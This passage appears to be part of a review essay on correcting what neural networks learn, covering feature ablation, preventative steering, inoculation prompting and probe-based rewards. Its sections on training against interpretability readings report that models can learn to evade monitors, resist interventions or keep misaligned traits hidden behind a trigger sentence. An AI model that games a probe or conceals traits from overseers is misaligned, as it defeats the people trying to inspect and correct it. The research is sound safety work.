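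Except in the payments case, the successful corrections fixed an error that someone could name in a word or two, such as relying on the gel, the band-aid or the opponent. Someone also knew in advance what the network should use instead, or at least where to find it, namely the leaf, the lesion or the ball. One decision could therefore correct a network on thousands of images at once. The fraud experts had no single error to remove and were often unsure of the right answer, and their many separate judgements brought only patchy improvement.

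These cases cannot show how often expert correction works. Researchers usually publish a case study because they found a fault and corrected it, at least in part. They seldom report networks in which an expert found no fault or objected to a legitimate cue. We therefore cannot tell from four published cases how many networks researchers tried.

Even without this selection, four cases would be too few. Suppose that someone had picked them at random and that all four counted as complete successes. A method that works only 47% of the time would still produce four successes in a row with probability

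0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

or about one time in twenty. The true success rate could therefore be below one half.

The cases also include failures. The same mask corrected one sugar beet network but not the other, and the same planted text was much harder to remove from VGG-16 than from the other two networks. A researcher who tried only one network could have reported either a success or a failure, depending on which one they chose.

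To measure a success rate, researchers would have to choose the networks in advance and plant faults in some of them without telling the experts which. They could then count the faults the experts found, the corrections that worked on new data, and the valid cues the experts wrongly rejected. The altered Atari games would suit part of such a study, but Blüml and colleagues tested the agents without trying to correct them.

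## Experiments in fine-tuning language models

A large language model can already do thousands of things before fine-tuning, and nobody could check its internal representations one by one, as people did with the heatmaps. Researchers who correct these representations therefore ask a person only to judge a short list of features or describe an unwanted trait in a sentence. An algorithm then applies that judgment or description to every training example.

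### Sixty-seven features and two professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and tested it on a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million weights. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could get every example right using gender alone. Waterbirds, by contrast, has a few training pictures that contradict the shortcut.

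The method has four steps.

1. Find the features that matter. Sparse autoencoders at many points in the model list its active features, and software estimates how much the classifier's error would change without each one:

   effect of removing a feature ≈ slope × (0 − the feature's value)

If a feature has a value of 2 and the slope of the error with respect to it is −0.3, setting the feature to zero raises the error by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. The slope can change as the value moves to zero, so the researchers combined slopes from ten points along that path. This left 67 features.

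2. Judge them. For each feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

3. Set the rejected features to zero for every biography.

4. If necessary, fine-tune the classifier on the original biographies to recover performance lost in the third step.

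Marks and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignored gender would choose the profession associated with a person's gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answers that matched gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
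| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With 67 human judgements and no balanced training data, the corrected classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Fine-tuning didn't bring the gender shortcut back, even though gender still predicted every answer in the biographies. Perhaps a model this small has few other ways to represent gender.

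Human judgement also beat gender labels on the worst group by 13 points. The choice of display mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried to judge neurons instead of features, they could interpret almost none and gave up. Workers in the earlier word-cloud study had struggled with features that mixed gender with a legitimate cue, and a sparse autoencoder is supposed to separate such mixtures.

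The judges, however, were the researchers, who had built the shortcut into the data and knew it was gender. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT can remove a shortcut that nobody has identified in advance. This experiment doesn't test that claim, since someone looking for gender will probably recognise a gender feature more easily than someone looking for anything odd. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the internal representations, and no one can judge a cue hidden in that remainder.

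Later experiments with SHIFT replaced the person with automated methods. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), software picked the 50 features most closely tied to the unwanted cue, and a language model filtered out those it judged uninterpretable. The method worked on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. Scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter had limited influence on the scores. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used no such filter. It tried removing between 1 and 200 features and chose the number that gave the best accuracy at predicting professions on separate labelled biographies.

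These experiments show that software can do the sorting once someone has identified the unwanted cue. They provide weaker evidence about whether software can also replace the person who identifies it.

### Deleting a trait or supplying it

Fine-tuning a chatbot often teaches it both a useful skill and an unwanted habit from the same text. In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed a remedy called concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the unwanted directions using the subtraction described earlier.

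Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in the same year. Their method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction during training. The direction is a persona vector, which stands for a character trait:

persona vector = average representation of replies with the trait − average representation of replies without it

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used the same recipe and had a language model write the replies. The person only has to name the trait. During fine-tuning, the software then changes each internal representation h to

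new h = h + α × persona vector

where α sets the strength.

Steering a model toward flattery during fine-tuning can keep it from learning flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training replies have a flattery level of 3 and that a single weight w, currently 1, sets the model's own level. Ordinary fine-tuning raises w to 3. If steering adds 2 during training, the model already produces a level of 3, so gradient descent leaves w at 1. When training ends and the steering stops, the model's flattery level returns to 1.

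Deleting the direction instead reduces the contribution of w to 0, but fitting the data still requires 3, so gradient descent will strengthen anything else in the model that can produce flattery. The same pressure made the sparrow classifier switch from the branch to the green background. Steering reduces this pressure, but only if someone chooses α well. In this example, an α of 1 lets w rise to 2, while an α of 3 pushes it down to 0, which makes the model less flattering than it was at the start. Real traits also overlap, so the vector may add traits other than the one it is named for.

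A sentence in the prompt can serve the same purpose as the vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in general. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples made the models much less harmful in general across three settings, although they still learned the narrow behaviour. The sentence also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and on Qwen-2.5-32b, which has 32 billion weights. A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), presents such prompts as simpler than preventative steering because they need no access to the model's internals.

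The trait can still survive in a less visible form. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes evidence that models may learn to show the trait when the sentence is present, which a test without the sentence would miss. In a small experiment with a model of about a billion weights, the sentences that best suppressed the trait also brought it back most strongly when they reappeared after training. The same paper says that companies do not commonly use preventative steering when training their products.

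### What 260,000 preferences teach

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from small datasets in which researchers planted the unwanted behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire tried four related methods on Dolci, a dataset that developers use in practice. The research institute Ai2 built Dolci, which contains about 260,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. Preference training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

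The user inspects the data before training starts. Software passes both replies through a language model and records which features are more active in the preferred one. It groups related features, has another language model describe them, and ranks the groups by how consistently they are more active in the preferred or the rejected replies. The user can then browse the list, read the examples and decide what the model should not learn, though Bhalla and colleagues did the browsing themselves.

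The list was a good guide to what training would do. Across the whole dataset, the predicted changes in features explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). They explained 58% for lessons tied to a particular kind of prompt, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

One behaviour involved writing stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred replies included the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, so training made the model more willing to write it. Ai2 (2026) concedes that few researchers would have thought to test for this behaviour. It is a better example of discovery than SHIFT's gender features, because nobody had deliberately introduced it.

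Finding a fault did not always mean that the researchers could correct it. Besides steering and written prompts, they tried removing the offending data and changing the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

Suppose the preferred reply has a reward of 2 and a trait score of 3, and the rejected reply has a reward of 1 and a trait score of 0. With λ at 0.5, the preferred reply's reward falls to 0.5, so training now favours the rejected one.

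In a controlled test, the researchers planted five traits, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the training data. After training, the model with the goblin habit mentioned goblins in about half its replies to one set of prompts. Most of the methods greatly reduced the planted traits, but removing individual words from the training signal worked less well on diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

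The real faults were harder to correct separately. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes one at a time, correcting one usually reduced the others as well. Corrections based on sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but reduced formatting less overall, possibly because an autoencoder splits "bold text" into several features and the correction covered only some of them.

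Training on the preferences had also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers tried to fix this in four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Only changing the reward fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. This result is encouraging for scaling to larger models, since the largest of the four has a thousand times as many weights as the model in the SHIFT experiment. Written prompts gave no consistent improvement, although they had worked against emergent misalignment.

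The methods did much worse on faults that occur only in a particular context. The researchers chose four: flattering users who ask about dubious physics, writing the unwanted fan fiction, inventing links on sensitive topics, and recognising which test a question comes from. The best method reduced each fault on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links. Even these did not return to their earlier level, according to Goodfire's own summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*.

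When the researchers deleted the matching fan fiction examples, the behaviour still increased. They found a larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training, and suspect that other preference data strengthened what the model had already learned. Flattery about physics was hard to remove because the model flattered users in general, and few examples in the preference data separated the two habits. People may therefore be able to identify a specific fault but have no precise way to remove it.

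Strengthening a trait was easier. Increasing the reward for playfulness made the model steadily more playful, but its scores on general tests fell roughly in proportion to the extra reward.

This kind of work also requires unusual access. Ai2 publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints, which allowed the researchers to trace a behaviour to particular examples. Ai2 has an interest in promoting open models, but it is right that outsiders could not repeat the analysis on a model whose training data are secret, although the model's developer could.

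### Splitting a training step into parts

Goodfire calls its wider programme "intentional design". The February 2026 essay that set it out describes using interpretability tools during training to decide what a model should learn from each example. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea, and what follows is the company's account unless another source is named.

In the earlier example of arithmetic in pirate talk, the score for each feature on the list is

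score = average over tokens of [feature strength × (gradient · feature direction)]

Suppose the text has three tokens, on which "pirate talk" has strengths of 2, 0 and 1. If the gradient's components along that feature are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the products are 0.6, 0 and 0.6, which average to a score of 0.4. The second token contributes nothing because the feature is inactive there. A feature that a training step would newly activate could therefore have a low score, so the list doesn't fully predict what the model will learn.

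A user could respond to the list with a sentence such as "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". Software would find the features whose labels match, and an algorithm would remove their contribution from the update. In a more ambitious version, a second language model would make these choices for every example by following written principles. People would write and check the principles instead of judging features, which would save a great deal of labour but make the result depend on the second model's judgement.

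Goodfire says the model gets round the obvious algorithm, which is to delete the pirate directions from the gradient. Each example still penalises the model for speaking plainly, so the pressure to learn pirate talk remains. The company's slogan is "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient. Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a summary of an interview with the company, describes the alternative as reshaping the loss so that training itself favours what people want.

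There is independent evidence that a blocked behaviour can return by another route. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five language models, with 3 to 14 billion weights each, to change their behaviour permanently, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. Training on example replies removed, on average, 69% of the effect of an edit that reduced refusals, but reversed only 0.4% of the edit itself. The models had largely recovered the behaviour through other changes to the weights.

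After training with human-feedback methods, the same edit lost only 2% of its effect. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each kind of training pushed against the edit. A block may therefore survive training, but surviving one training run is poor evidence that it will survive another.

Goodfire says other algorithms can select the arithmetic and leave out the pirate talk, but the essay doesn't explain how they work or report a measured result for this example. Goodfire also acknowledges that a developer could solve the problem in simpler ways, such as pairing each pirate solution with a plain one and training the model to prefer the plain version. The company says its current techniques can shape "relatively simple behaviors" and that shaping complex ones is a long-term goal.

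### The dispute over training on internal readings

An objection raised against intentional design also applies to much of the work on human correction. If training rewards a model for producing the right readings on an interpretability tool, the tool may become less reliable. People would then lose their way of seeing what needs correcting.

Critics in a forum discussion titled *goodfire and training on interpretability* call training of this kind "The Most Forbidden Technique". They argue that a model trained to produce a good reading on an interpretability tool can change either its behaviour or what the tool measures. If the second is easier, the reading improves but the behaviour stays the same. Experiments have found that models can learn to evade monitors when training rewards them for satisfying those monitors, and Goodfire accepts that naive versions of the approach fail for this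 reason.

One contributor wonders whether Goodfire's method is fundamentally different from penalising a bad reading, because it splits the gradient into labelled parts and chooses among them. Another replies that this would help only if people knew and correctly understood every part, because otherwise the pressure to learn would shift to the parts that nobody understands.

The reply is persuasive about deleting directions, because gradient descent can use whatever an autoencoder fails to reproduce as readily as the rest. It is less clearly right about methods like preventative steering, which try to remove the reason for learning the trait. If steering accounted for the trait completely, there would be little pressure left to learn it another way. The disagreement therefore depends on how completely a correction can account for what the data teach, and Bhalla and colleagues' results with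 overlapping traits suggest that it is often incomplete.

One contributor to the discussion also offers a qualified defence of using internal readings as rewards. They suggest that human compassion works somewhat like this, since people feel rewarded or distressed by what they believe about a distant friend, and compassion does not usually disappear with age. The analogy shows at most that a stable arrangement is possible. The contributor thinks that some ways of connecting a reading to a reward would make matters worse, and that researchers still need a theory of which ones are safe.

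### A probe on a frozen copy

Goodfire's main answer to the critics is an experiment on hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with about 12 billion weights, on factual questions from a set of roughly 20,000. The questions require long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

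A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked claims in Gemma's answers with the help of web searches. The researchers used its verdicts to train probes that read Gemma's internal representations. One probe located factual claims, and another flagged those that were probably false. Gemma then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and training used

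reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

An untrained copy of Gemma scored legibility and relevance. The reward multiplied these scores by the probe score, so an unreadable correction would receive almost no reward even if it scored well on the probe.

The reward probes read the frozen copy's internal representations as it processed text written by the trained model. The trained model therefore could not raise its reward by changing its own internal representations, the most direct way to fool the probes, unless its text also changed. It could still learn to write text that scores well without being true, and the checks on legibility and relevance only partly prevent this.

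After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The figure has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made later claims more accurate.
- 13 points came from retracting or correcting false claims after the model had made them.

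Only the first part improves the model's unaided answers. The other two require the probes to keep running after training, and the 58% also depends on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and choosing among them. When the researchers did not insert the corrections into the answer, the reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the monitor and inserted corrections. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, puts the untrained model's gain from seeing the inserted corrections at 24.9%. Training helped, but much of the 58% reduction comes from checking the answers as the model writes them.

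With corrections inserted, the monitor caught only 56% of the false claims, though 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Of the false claims it caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. The system therefore dealt properly with about a third of the false claims that the trained model still made.

Training had small side effects. The largest change on ten standard tests was a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on a general knowledge test. The model's answers contained an average of 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not become more accurate just by saying less. Inserting corrections as the model wrote lowered the average to 59.1 and, in rare cases, caused the text to break down.

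Using probes was also cheaper than asking Gemini to judge every response. The researchers spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that Gemini would have cost at least $344,000.

The most important finding for the dispute is that the probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, the rate of successful corrections and retractions hardly changed. This is good evidence against the view that any training on an internal reading must quickly ruin it. However, the result comes from a single training run, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point". Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that with more optimisation, evading the probe might become easier than learning the behaviour.

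The evaluation is weakened by its reliance on Gemini, which both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini systematically mistook certain true claims for false ones, the probes would learn the mistake, training would reward it and the evaluation would count it as an improvement. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

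The experiment did not test the method that the critics were discussing, because it used the probe's score as a reward and never split a gradient into labelled parts. It also provides little evidence about human correction. People chose the goal and checked samples, but a language model made the judgements that trained the probes. The approach suits hallucination because a web search can often settle whether a claim is true. The behaviours that Prasad and colleagues want to work on next include excessive deference, which no search could settle.

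Results from the same company also partly support the critics. When Bhalla and colleagues used steering to strengthen refusals during training, the steering direction had less effect on the finished model, and recalculating it from that model restored only part of the effect. Steering the preferred replies had worked against what the data taught, which the researchers concluded gave the model "an incentive to fight the intervention". The direction kept more of its effect when they steered the rejected replies to account for the unwanted lesson in the data. Whether a reading survives training may therefore depend on how people use it as well as on the tool that produces it.

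Goodfire suggests keeping some tools out of training so that people can use them to check the finished model. Tools that run at every training step must use little compute, which favours sparse autoencoders. A final test happens once and can take much longer, so developers could reserve activation oracles and automated investigators for it. The company recognises that if all the tools depend on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, a change that makes one tool's readings inaccurate may do the same to the others. It describes every solution to this problem so far, including its own, as hypothetical, and says that any solution would need extensive testing before developers used it to train a leading model.

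## Measurements of how legibility and labour change with scale

An expert who spends a minute on each of the 112 bird concepts in Koh and colleagues' model can check the whole list in under two hours. Anthropic's largest published dictionary in May 2024 listed 34 million features from its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. At the same speed, one person would need

34,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 283 working years

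where 2,000 is the number of hours in a working year. A hundred people would still need almost three years. The network changes as it trains, so they might have to repeat the check, and ten checkpoints would take about 2,830 working years. On screens of 32 features, roughly the most that people wanted to see at once, a single pass would fill more than a million screens.

The one-minute figure is a guess. Ramaswamy and colleagues' online workers needed about two seconds per concept, and at that rate one pass would take about nine years. But they only had to spot a named thing in a photograph, whereas someone correcting a network has to work out what a feature responds to and decide whether the network should use it.

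Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, estimated that it would cost around $25,000 to have about 30 people judge each of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, an old image classifier. A unit here is one output channel of a layer, similar to a neuron. At the same price per unit, judging 34 million features would cost about $120 million. The judgments would show only whether people can interpret the features, not which features are wrong.

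Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so 34 million is not a fixed property of the model. A smaller dictionary would be quicker to check, but it would merge some concepts and leave out others.

### Ways to check fewer features

Nobody proposes checking every feature, and ranking features by their effect on the network's answers saves the most work. After ranking, Marks and colleagues had only 67 features to judge, which would take about an hour at a minute each. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a gradient-based ranking of this kind for a language model's own neurons. They found that the neurons in its MLP layers, which process each token separately, describe the model's computation as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does. If that holds widely, people could skip training a sparse autoencoder.

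A ranking depends on the examples used to compute it. Suppose a feature changes the loss by 5, but only on one example in 10,000. Its average effect is 0.0005, so it ranks below a harmless feature that changes the loss by 0.001 on every example. A shortcut that matters only in rare cases can therefore rank low, unless someone already suspects it and ranks the features on those cases alone.

Sampling avoids this bias. If an expert checks 3,000 features chosen at random and finds no fault, the share of faulty features is probably below 0.1%, because a higher share would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time:

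(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This takes 50 hours and gives a good estimate of how clean the network is. But 0.1% of 34 million is still 34,000 features, and the chance that the sample includes any particular feature that needs correcting is about 1 in 11,000.

Software can also write the labels, so that a person reads a phrase instead of studying examples. Willison, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, describes how in 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2. OpenAI then grouped similar explanations and had GPT-4 name each group. With a thousand features to a group, 34 million features would make 34,000 groups, which one person could read in about 570 hours. But a group called "birds and their surroundings" might contain a feature for twigs that the person should have rejected.

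More recent systems do more than read examples and write a phrase. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate and describe neurons, then tested the descriptions, for example by using them to predict how the neurons would respond to other text. Such tests catch descriptions that fit only a few examples.

Even so, a plausible label is weak evidence that the network learned the corresponding concept. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) cites research in which random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on standard tests, including tests of how interpretable their features were. Adebayo runs Guide Labs, which sells an alternative to these tools, but the finding is a good reason to compare any score for labels with that of a random baseline.

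### Labels that go out of date

Feature labels can go stale because the same direction in the latent space may come to mean something else as training changes the weights.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and at epoch 25 the network represents a striped chest as (1, 0) and a branch as (0, 1). A feature equal to the first number is correctly labelled "striped chest". By epoch 40, training has changed these representations to (0.6, 0.8) for a striped chest and (0.8, −0.6) for a branch. The feature is now 0.6 for a striped chest and 0.8 for a branch, so the label is wrong, although the network's answers may be as good as before because later layers have changed to match. If a person had set training to strengthen the "striped chest" feature, it would now mainly strengthen the branch.

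What a neuron detects can also broaden during training. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A label written early in training would have been correct at first but too narrow later.

Software can look for stale labels by running the same inputs through the network at each checkpoint and comparing the features' values. People then need to recheck only the features that changed. If 5% of the 34 million features changed between checkpoints (an invented figure), each recheck would take 14 working years, and ten checkpoints would take about 410 years instead of 2,830. The comparison can miss changes that do not show up on the chosen inputs.

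Labels may last longer in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. Other researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models faults, such as hidden triggers or emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had. This agrees with the earlier finding that activation oracles still worked on fine-tuned models. It also supports correcting a model late, when its concepts have settled, although a shortcut may have settled by then too.

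Neurons have a practical advantage over autoencoder features for correction during training, because a neuron keeps its place in the network from one epoch to the next, even if its meaning shifts.

### Whether larger models are harder to read

Labour also depends on how long it takes to understand each unit, which could rise or fall as models grow. A larger network has more capacity, so it might represent each concept with its own unit. But it might also learn concepts that people have no words for.

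Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit they judged, online workers saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

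People were right about 80% of the time for every model. Neither more weights nor more training data made the units easier to read, and units in the most recent designs were slightly harder to read than those in GoogLeNet. Images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than ordinary photographs did.

The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new pictures were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. The researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme pictures on two models. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a picture still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do. People who were given artificial pictures as the explanation then did little better than chance. Units that were easy to read in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

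This matters for correction because most displays show a person the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Someone might approve a unit after seeing nine images of striped sparrows, even though it responds far more often, but more weakly, to grass stems.

The experiment covers single units in models that are very small by current standards, and a worker could pick the right picture without being able to say what the unit detects. Still, if individual units remain equally legible as networks grow, the labour of reading a network rises in proportion to its number of units.

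### Neurons with one main meaning

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that the outlook is much better than this. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had long used it as evidence that networks use the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts. He now says it detects a V shape. According to a report in the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

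The same report gives Cammarata's figures for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7% of them. With current AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for each of about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500. A sample of this size puts the true share within about 4 percentage points of 70%, provided one accepts his standard for "one main meaning".

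In the essay he also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer model with about 32 billion weights. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The models, the tools and the standard all differ. The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same network, so they show that better tools and a looser or better definition can greatly change the result even when the weights stay the same.

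Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on his threshold for counting weak responses and on what he regards as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study had the same difficulty when the pictures became less extreme.

Neither study found that size alone decided whether people could read a network. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture, in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. The studies disagree about architecture, since he credits newer designs with making the last layer almost entirely legible, while Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit.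 But they measured legibility very differently. Zimmermann and colleagues had online workers compare two pictures, whereas Cammarata is a specialist who has studied these neurons for years. Even he had looked at the cat and car pictures hundreds of times before he asked what they had in common, so a minute per feature may be optimistic.

Larger models also have more units to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an unreviewed blog post, measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token. The method keeps the most active neurons in each layer, sets the rest to zero, and finds the smallest number that can be kept without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but a person tracing a single token would still have about twenty times as many neurons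 to read in the largest model.

### Partial meanings and complete pictures

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding part of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Labelling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to examine.

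Even without odd combinations, small gaps in understanding add up. If a behaviour depends on ten neurons and a person understands each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of understanding all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Using the 70% from GPT-2 XL gives about 3%. The calculation is too pessimistic if neurons constrain one another's meaning, as Cammarata argues they do. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer makes the next one easier.

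IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda also thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is harsher. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Hilton and Cammarata are probably measuring different things, since someone can name most of a machine's parts without being able to explain much of what it does.

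Some of the evidence on combinations is encouraging for correction. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A person who judged this neuron only by its inputs would probably conclude that it mixes unrelated concepts and remove it.

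The same study found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. People can read such a fact, but they usually have to change many neurons to alter it. They also have to judge whether a clearly labelled cue is legitimate, since a V shape may be a good sign of a cat's face but a bad one in a network that is supposed to recognise cats from behind.

It is an open question whether any of this holds for frontier models, which have millions of neurons. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. Goodfire had described in February 2026 how to collect internal representations from a trillion-weight model, so the engineering is possible. But the published measurements are narrower. As inneratom-ai points out, Tigges and colleagues' paper, which was meant to supply the technical evidence for the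 essay, took its sparsity figures from a single model with 35 billion weights.

Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports on a Goodfire training technique from November 2026 that uses probes to reward a model for solving a task in the right way. Goodfire had tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects internal concepts to become cleaner as models grow. The company is betting on this but has yet to test it.

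### A language model with built-in concepts

Guide Labs took the other approach and built the concepts in from the start, as in a concept bottleneck model. Its language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. Adebayo describes it in a 2026 revision of his essay. Each prediction is a sum of contributions:

prediction = supervised concepts + discovered concepts + residual

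The roughly 33,000 supervised concepts have names from the start, because software labels the training text with them. The model learns about 100,000 more by itself, such as British spelling or the word "you" across six languages. The residual holds whatever neither set of concepts covers.

At a minute per concept, one person could check the supervised concepts in 550 hours and both lists in about 2,200 hours, just over a working year. A team of ten could check both lists in under six weeks. This is the strongest case so far that a person could go through the whole concept list of a large language model, although software wrote the labels, which people would also have to check.

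The residual is the weak point because it can contain a shortcut that belongs to no listed concept, much as extra information leaked around the concept lists in the bird models. How much this matters depends on how much the residual contributes, and to which predictions. A model that relied on it for 2% of a typical answer and 60% of a rare dangerous one would look very legible on average.

Guide Labs says the model performs about as well as models trained on 1.5 to 7 times more data. This comparison does not isolate the concepts' effect on accuracy, which would require an otherwise identical model trained on the same text without them. Adebayo reports no such comparison and cites no independent test, so any loss of accuracy is uncertain.

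The company also reports that suppressing certain concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. This correction happens at prediction time rather than during training, but it shows that one decision about a concept can replace many labels, at least on the company's own test.

### Training that waits for an answer

Stopping a large training run is expensive, even for a quick judgement. In *Interactive Training 2*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a person or a language model adjust a run in progress. It changes settings such as the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) or the mix of training data rather than internal representations, but the practical problems are similar.

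The training program lists what people and AI agents may change, and their requests join a queue. When training reaches a point the developer has marked as safe, the program checks the request, applies or rejects it, and logs the result before the next step. The log also records who made each request and what happened afterwards, so it would be just as useful for tracing a bad correction of an internal concept.

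In the published examples, GPT-5.5 decides what to change. In one, it could intervene every 100 steps while a small language model was fine-tuned for 1,000 steps to classify sentiment. Training pauses while GPT-5.5 writes its reply, because the system cannot yet use a reply that arrives after training has moved on. Scores generally improved from the first run to the best later run, but Zhang and colleagues say the runs are not controlled comparisons. Each run restarted training with notes from earlier runs, so some of the gain may come from having several tries.

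A person is much slower than a language model. HILL's small networks could easily wait while people arranged 10 or 13 classes. Suppose instead that a run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and an expert needs two hours to check 112 concepts at each of ten checkpoints. The idle chips would cost

10,000 × $2 × 2 × 10 = $400,000

on top of the expert's pay. Letting training continue during the check avoids the idle time, but the correction then applies to weights that no longer exist, and the labels behind it may have gone stale.

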